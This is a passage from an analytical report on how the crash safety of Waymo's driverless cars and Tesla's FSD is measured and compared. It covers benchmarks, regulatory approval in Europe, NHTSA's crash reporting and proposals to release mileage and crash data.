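The research uses third-party liability claims, which other people make for damage or injuries blamed on the insured vehicle. In a first study of 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. Swiss Re took the human claims from the same zip codes but had to estimate the insured drivers' mileage, which could be inaccurate, according to Chen and Shladover (2024) in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*.

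A second study covered 25 million miles and added a benchmark of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo gives these results:

| Baseline | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven cars | 88% | 92% |
| Human-driven cars, model years 2018–2021 | 86% | 90% |

Waymo's advantage hardly changed. The figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had 14% fewer property damage claims than all human-driven cars (1 − 0.12 ÷ 0.14) and 20% fewer injury claims (1 − 0.08 ÷ 0.10). Both estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

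The gap between new and old cars in liability claims is smaller than the IIHS death rates might suggest, probably because these claims measure harm to other people, while a car's weight and structure mostly protect its own occupants. A comparison of driver deaths therefore needs to adjust more for a Tesla's age and weight than a comparison of liability claims does.

A stricter baseline also matters more when the claimed advantage is smaller. If a system had 50% fewer injury claims than all cars, it would have only 37.5% fewer than a group that had 20% fewer than average. Even a baseline of recent cars isn't a close match, because it mixes small and large cars, and cheap and expensive ones.

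### Comparing crashes without mileage

Most companies that run driverless cars do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. Jang therefore compared the mix of crash types instead. The study used 828 crashes of automated cars from 2021 to 2024, and a language model sorted the companies' descriptions of them into the crash types that NHTSA uses for its national sample of police-reported crashes.

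The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human-driven cars. The share of single-vehicle crashes was also smaller. These shares don't measure how often driverless cars crash, because a fleet could have twice as many crashes of every type and still have the same mix.

Quasi-induced exposure, the method MITRE tested for emergency braking, comes closer to a crash rate. It uses the number of times a car is struck from behind in place of its mileage. Human drivers as a group strike the car ahead about as often as they are struck from behind, so their ratio is about 1. For driverless cars, Jang found a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23), or about 12 strikes for every 100 times struck.

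The ratio is misleading if the system itself changes how often its cars are struck. The IIHS study can be used to check this because it includes Waymo's mileage. In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars struck the car ahead twice and were struck from behind 13 times, a ratio of 0.15. But they were struck 40% less often per mile than human-driven cars, so being struck was an imperfect substitute for distance. They struck other cars 91% less often per mile, or 0.09 times the human rate. Quasi-induced exposure therefore understated Waymo's advantage, although with so few crashes the difference could be due to chance.

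Jang also found that tow-aways in the federal reports are a poor measure of severity for these fleets, because companies collect a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other vehicle was towed. The reports' narratives can also mislead, because the companies write them. Of 26 crashes in which the coded data showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, the language model identified only seven from the narratives. Jang therefore used the coded data to calculate the ratio.

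### Deaths and other objections

In January, Zipper (2026) argued in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* that there is still too little evidence, especially on deaths. Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that this is a worse record than that of the average American driver, which is about one death every 80 million miles.

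That comparison has the same problem as Tesla's. The national figure covers all roads, including freeways. It also counts deaths, while the Waymo figure counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo, including those with several vehicles. The IIHS study allows a closer match. Human drivers in Waymo's areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes on non-freeway roads, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's two fatal crashes are 29% fewer than expected, rather than 26% more.

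Neither figure is very informative, because with two events, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 2.6 times the matched human rate. Raifman and Koopman both told Zipper that Waymo had not driven far enough for a clear answer, and Koopman estimated that it would take about 2 billion miles. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, agreed that the mileage was too low to draw conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

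Waymo instead combines deaths with serious injuries, and Zipper objects that this category is more likely to have missing data. At the human rate, only about six of the 58 expected crashes with serious injury or death would have been fatal. Waymo had three such crashes, and if they include both known fatal crashes, two of the three killed someone. The 95% reduction is good evidence that severe crashes as a whole fell, but it doesn't show that deaths fell by as much.

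Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that Waymo drives mostly on slow urban streets, so comparing it with human drivers is "not apples to apples". Leaving out freeways answers only part of this objection. In the IIHS data, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Researchers can't adjust for this difference because they lack mileage by speed limit. Liu also wanted an unbiased analysis. Waymo pointed to its public datasets, and the IIHS study has since provided an outside analysis.

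Another objection is that Waymo's cars drive about half of their California miles without passengers, so there is nobody inside to injure. Jang estimated that this explains about 42% of the difference in how often crashes cause injuries. Waymo accepts that empty cars account for part of its advantage, but replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes.

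Software updates are harder to deal with. Koopman suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because the old record may not apply to the new version. Waymo replies that splitting the miles would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent miles make up most of the total anyway. Its published counts suggest that the crash rate has fallen, which the overall average hides. Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in its first 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million, and about 45 in the 200 million miles since, or 0.22 per million. The lower rate is reassuring about past updates, but it doesn't rule out a harmful one in future.

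### What would work for FSD

Most of this method would work for partial automation. Tesla could compare airbag crashes only with other airbag crashes, correct for unreported crashes, and publish uncertainty intervals for each type of crash. It could also release miles and crashes by county, as Waymo does by city, so that researchers could build the human benchmark from state police records. Tesla currently keeps its underlying crash data secret, according to the Reuters investigation in Carrier Management.

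A local benchmark would be harder for Tesla to build, because its customers drive in every state. The federal crash sample that Tesla uses cannot be broken down by state or city, and states record crashes in different ways. But a few large states would supply more than enough human miles, and limiting the benchmark to recent cars in the same places would make it fairer still.

Quasi-induced exposure could be especially useful because it partly corrects for selective use. If drivers switch FSD on mainly in light traffic, their cars will both strike others and be struck less often, so some of the bias cancels. Tesla could compare the ratio of strikes to times struck with FSD on and with it off. Outsiders could not make that comparison from the federal reports, which cover only crashes with the system on or recently on.

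Even so, matching the benchmark by county or road could not fully correct for drivers choosing when to use FSD. Waymo's figures avoid this problem because software drives every mile in them, so no driver can take over before a difficult junction and keep it out of the record. Waymo does choose where it operates, but a benchmark from the same places accounts for much of that.

The other difference is that FSD has a driver who can brake when the software misses a pedestrian. Waymo's cars have nobody on board to do this, so their mistakes are much more likely to end in crashes that the benchmark counts. With FSD, the benchmark would still measure the driver and the software together. Waymo does have remote staff who can advise its cars in unusual situations. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a safety claim is incomplete without details of this help, although an outside audit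 found that Waymo's programme meets industry standards.

A good safety record under human supervision cannot show how the software would perform alone. In an early comparison in San Francisco, Chen and Shladover found that automated cars with safety drivers crashed about as often per mile as human Uber drivers. Without safety drivers, Waymo's cars crashed less often than the Uber drivers, and Cruise's crashed more often. The samples were too small to establish how safe either company's cars were, but the supervised record, which pooled several companies, did not indicate that the two would differ.

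## What regulators have been shown and what they collect

In the European Union, a carmaker needs approval from a vehicle authority before it can offer a system like FSD (Supervised), so regulators there have had to weigh Tesla's evidence in advance. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in later if it finds a defect. The cars it oversees already cover tens of millions of miles a day with FSD on, but NHTSA does not routinely collect those mileage figures.

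### Tesla's submissions in Europe

In November 2024 Tesla sent RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, a letter that linked to its US safety report and said "increased usage" of Full Self-Driving (FSD) "leads to safer roads", according to Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (2026). RDW approved FSD for Dutch roads on 10 April 2026. Soon afterwards Ivan Komusanac, a Tesla policy manager, asked Swedish regulators to approve it too. Slides attached to his request claimed that cars on FSD travel more than seven times as far between crashes as the average US driver, and that FSD could have saved 32,000 lives.

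Both claims use the mismatched tow-away baseline. Tesla says it also shared its European dashboard with regulators in April. The dashboard is better evidence because it compares FSD with manually driven Teslas.

How much the US figures influenced regulators is unclear. Anders Eriksson of the Swedish Transport Agency told Reuters that regulators there "look beyond headline figures". In Norway, which is outside the EU, the road official Stein-Helge Mundal told Tesla enthusiasts that the company's figures "are self-produced" and hard to match with official accident statistics. But a Greek regulator, whose country planned to approve FSD, cited data "from the other side of the Atlantic" that showed a very significant drop in accidents. The Greek transport ministry would not say whether the data came from Tesla.

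Another reason to set the US figures aside is that cars in Europe run different software. RDW writes that the US version of FSD is "NOT comparable" to the European one. If so, even a perfectly matched American comparison would be weak evidence about the European system. That would also weaken an argument against approval from ETSC, the European Transport Safety Council, which asked ministers in a letter why their countries should adopt a system that US authorities are investigating for running red lights.

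### What the Dutch approval rests on

RDW says it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". Sterling's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval* reports that the minister, Vincent Karremans, told parliament the same in June. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, along with data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD. RDW compared test vehicles using FSD with the most recent Tesla models without it, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

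That baseline is much better than the US average, because it matches the make, age and safety equipment of the cars. But 1.8 million kilometres is too short to compare crash rates. At the rates Tesla has reported for manual driving in Europe, cars would have between 0.4 and 1.2 collisions over that distance, depending on the roads. RDW must therefore have judged the system mainly by how the cars behaved. RDW doesn't say who drove the test vehicles. In Tesla's European study, trained company drivers used FSD and ordinary owners drove the other cars.

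In April, RDW called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems", and in June "at least as safe as other driver assistance systems". RDW published no data for either statement, according to Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret*. Neither statement compares FSD with a person driving a similar new car without it.

RDW granted the approval under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, plus an exemption under Article 39 of EU vehicle law, according to EVXL's *Tesla Fed Misleading FSD Safety Numbers to European Regulators, Reuters Finds* (2026). Tesla needed the exemption because EU rules allow hands-free systems only on highways.

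E-mails obtained by Reuters show that Tesla repeatedly tried to make the review less intensive and pushed, with some success, to set the terms of the testing, according to Claims Journal. Five experts on automated-vehicle regulation read the e-mails and worried that the conciliatory tone reflected on RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that contact with a manufacturer is a routine part of any assessment and does not compromise its independence.

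Tesla must now report to RDW every month instead of every year. In June, RDW wrote that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". Tesla reported three collisions on smaller roads over 23.6 million kilometres. RDW does not define "relevant incident", so it may have known about all three collisions and decided they did not count.

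### The vote in the European Union

EU-wide approval requires yes votes in a technical committee from at least 15 of the 27 member states, with at least 65% of the EU's population. The vote expected in October did not take place. The committee planned only 25 minutes of further discussion for its 6 October meeting, according to Loupia (2026), in *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*. Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that the next meeting was then postponed to 15 December. A rejection would invalidate the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already granted, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026).

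Most of the known objections concern how the car behaves. Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) quotes a Swedish investigator, Hans Nordin, who was "quite surprised" that Tesla allowed FSD to exceed speed limits. A Finnish official, Jukka Juhola, asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h. Nordic regulators also asked how the car would handle moose, and several worried that drivers could get around the safeguards against phone use or be misled by the name "Full Self-Driving". France objected to the speeding and to weak checks on drivers' attention.

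ETSC's objection concerns the choice of baseline more directly. ETSC argues that independent research has found no safety benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires. IIHS takes essentially the same position, based mostly on studies of older systems.

Some officials were impressed. A Danish regulator wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen's rush hour, and a Dutch regulator praised how FSD handled the roads around the Arc de Triomphe. Finland's transport agency has observed that the system often makes safer decisions than a human driver, though it doubts that drivers could safely retake control after a sudden mistake. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister publicly supported fast approval in October. On 4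 December, the French minister said that France would also vote yes. Germany and France have about a third of the EU's population, so together they could almost have blocked approval.

To meet the objections, Tesla tightened driver monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. It also cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, which RDW approved in November, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). Where the limit is 50 km/h, the car's maximum speed falls from 75 km/h to 55 km/h. The European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can get EU-wide approval, according to *Tesla Assisted Driving* (Jakobi).

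A regulator can decide without a crash rate that a car should not drive at 75 in a 50 zone, but it needs one to decide whether FSD will reduce injuries. To judge the effect on injuries, other countries are relying heavily on Dutch research that the public cannot see. Tesla's changes also make its earlier European crash figures less useful, because they come from cars with the looser speed margin.

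### What NHTSA collects

Each crash report that manufacturers file under the Standing General Order includes the vehicle identification number, whether the system was engaged, the worst injury alleged, the car's movement before the crash and whether airbags deployed, according to a supporting statement from the Department of Transportation. The identification number gives NHTSA each car's model and year.

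NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how many cars have driver-assistance systems or how far people drive using them. The agency warns that it has not adjusted its crash data for "any measure of exposure". When NHTSA published the first batch, Traffic Technology Today noted that manufacturers held the mileage and vehicle numbers, and that without them nobody could use the reports to compare manufacturers' safety.

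If NHTSA also collected mileage, it could calculate a crash rate for driving with the system on, but not for the same cars driven by hand, because manufacturers do not have to report those crashes.

NHTSA recently cut the number of fields in the order and ended duplicate reports from several companies about the same crash. It says these changes significantly reduced the reporting burden, and it is now seeking to extend the order for three years. In comments to the agency, IIHS asked for standardised reporting of miles travelled and a closer match with other crash data, based on its experience using the reports to study driverless cars.

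### The senators' letter and NHTSA's position

On 16 June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims. Their letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026) repeats the main objections to Tesla's figures. The senators also point out that a company can comply fully with the order while misrepresenting its safety record, because NHTSA does not require anyone to check published statistics.

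They asked NHTSA to collect miles travelled, the number of vehicles in use, crash severity, road type and operating conditions, and the data and methods behind any public claim about safety. They also asked for reports of incidents without a crash, such as traffic violations and cars blocking emergency vehicles. Their five questions included whether NHTSA had evaluated the "seven times safer" and "ten times safer" claims, and why it lets Tesla redact so much. They asked for answers by 6 July. It is unclear whether NHTSA has replied.

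The senators said NHTSA had recently described the order as an early warning of defects, not a programme for producing comparable scorecards. They argued that the agency "should close that gap, not accept it".

NHTSA's position is reasonable for many defects. In May 2026 it had four open investigations into FSD and Autopilot, including one into cars that failed to stop at red lights or turned into oncoming traffic. Running a red light is a fault whatever the car's overall crash rate. But an early-warning system works better with mileage data, because without it NHTSA cannot tell whether a rise in crash reports, like Tesla's since 2024, reflects a safety problem or just more use.

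NHTSA can demand mileage data when it investigates a defect, as it did for its Autosteer analysis. Routine reports in a fixed format would make gaps like those in the Autosteer data easier to notice.

Senator Markey has also introduced the AV Safety Data Act, which would make NHTSA require mileage reports, according to a press release from his office (2026). The release describes the bill as covering autonomous vehicles, so it may not apply to FSD (Supervised), which is partial automation.

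When Reuters asked NHTSA about Tesla's safety claims, the agency referred the questions to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising. Carrier Management reported in May that the FTC declined to comment and had brought no enforcement action against Tesla. NHTSA receives the crash reports, so the FTC would have to get the data from NHTSA or Tesla to test a claim.

### The data a matched comparison needs

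The table lists the minimum data outsiders would need to compare driving with FSD on and off in similar cars and conditions.

| Data | Who holds it | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Miles by road class, system on and off | Tesla | North American totals for 2024 and 2025 |
| The same miles by state, hour and weather | Tesla, at least in part; weather records can fill in the rest | Nothing |
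| Crashes by severity in the same categories, system on and off | Tesla; police for reported crashes; NHTSA for crashes with the system on or recently on | Tesla's totals by road class, and redacted federal reports |
| Deaths | NHTSA | Deaths by vehicle model, without a reliable record of system use |
| Model and model year for all these miles and crashes | Tesla; state agencies for registrations; NHTSA for reported crashes | Registrations and deaths by model, but not miles by system use |

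State motor vehicle agencies handle registration and titling, according to AAMVA's *Comments of the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators* (2026). Their records can therefore show which cars are on the road, but not when a driver switches FSD on. Only Tesla can supply that data, which every comparison of driving with the system on and off requires.

The file would be small. With four road classes, 50 states, four parts of the day, three kinds of weather and the system on or off, it would have

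4 × 50 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 4,800 rows

Splitting each row among 20 groups of models and years would give 96,000 rows, which still fits in an ordinary spreadsheet. Each row would need the miles driven and the number of crashes at each severity level. For crashes with the system off, Tesla should also give the time since the driver last used it, so researchers could replace the five-second rule with a longer one.

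An analyst could then compare FSD's crashes with the number expected from manual driving in similar conditions. This would remove much, but not all, of the bias from selective use. Traffic can vary greatly within one hour and road class, and the file would not show whether FSD users are more careful drivers than other owners.

Comparing Teslas with peer vehicles would require similar data from other carmakers. Many older cars do not record when their driver-assistance system is on, so researchers studying those cars would have to use odometer readings, police reports and insurance claims.

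### Confidentiality and cost

Regulators have some reason to protect what companies give them. Test designs and software details could help a competitor, and a company that fears disclosure may share less. In April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW to confirm that it would "never" release a document, and said Tesla could not provide more information until RDW had settled the matter. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Regulators in six European countries, including Germany, Norway and Denmark, also told Reuters they could not release data on FSD's testing or performance.

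This argument is much weaker for counts of miles and crashes, which reveal almost nothing about how the software works. Waymo publishes its miles by map cell, and Tesla has already published its miles by road class. Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds who has helped draft European rules on automated driving, told Reuters he saw no reason why details of RDW's tests and Tesla's performance "couldn't be public".

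Secrecy also makes it harder to correct exaggerated claims. The Norwegian road authority, which has seen the Dutch data, has told drivers that Tesla's public statistics make the cars look safer than those data do, but the drivers cannot check this. In the United States, outsiders could check NHTSA's Autosteer claim only after a lawsuit.

Privacy is a better reason for caution, because if only one Tesla drove on a snowy night in a thinly populated state, its row in the data could reveal where the owner was. Tesla could merge rows with few cars, or give the full data to researchers who agree to keep them confidential. Dudley Curtis of ETSC told Reuters that Tesla should "give the data to a university" and have a qualified researcher verify its claims.

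Cost is a weak objection to requiring mileage data from Tesla, since its cars already send it. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for the Dutch review. That is about €9 for each of the nearly 40,000 Dutch cars that had FSD by June. Carmakers whose vehicles do not send data automatically would have a stronger case, so NHTSA could start by requiring mileage only from carmakers whose vehicles do.
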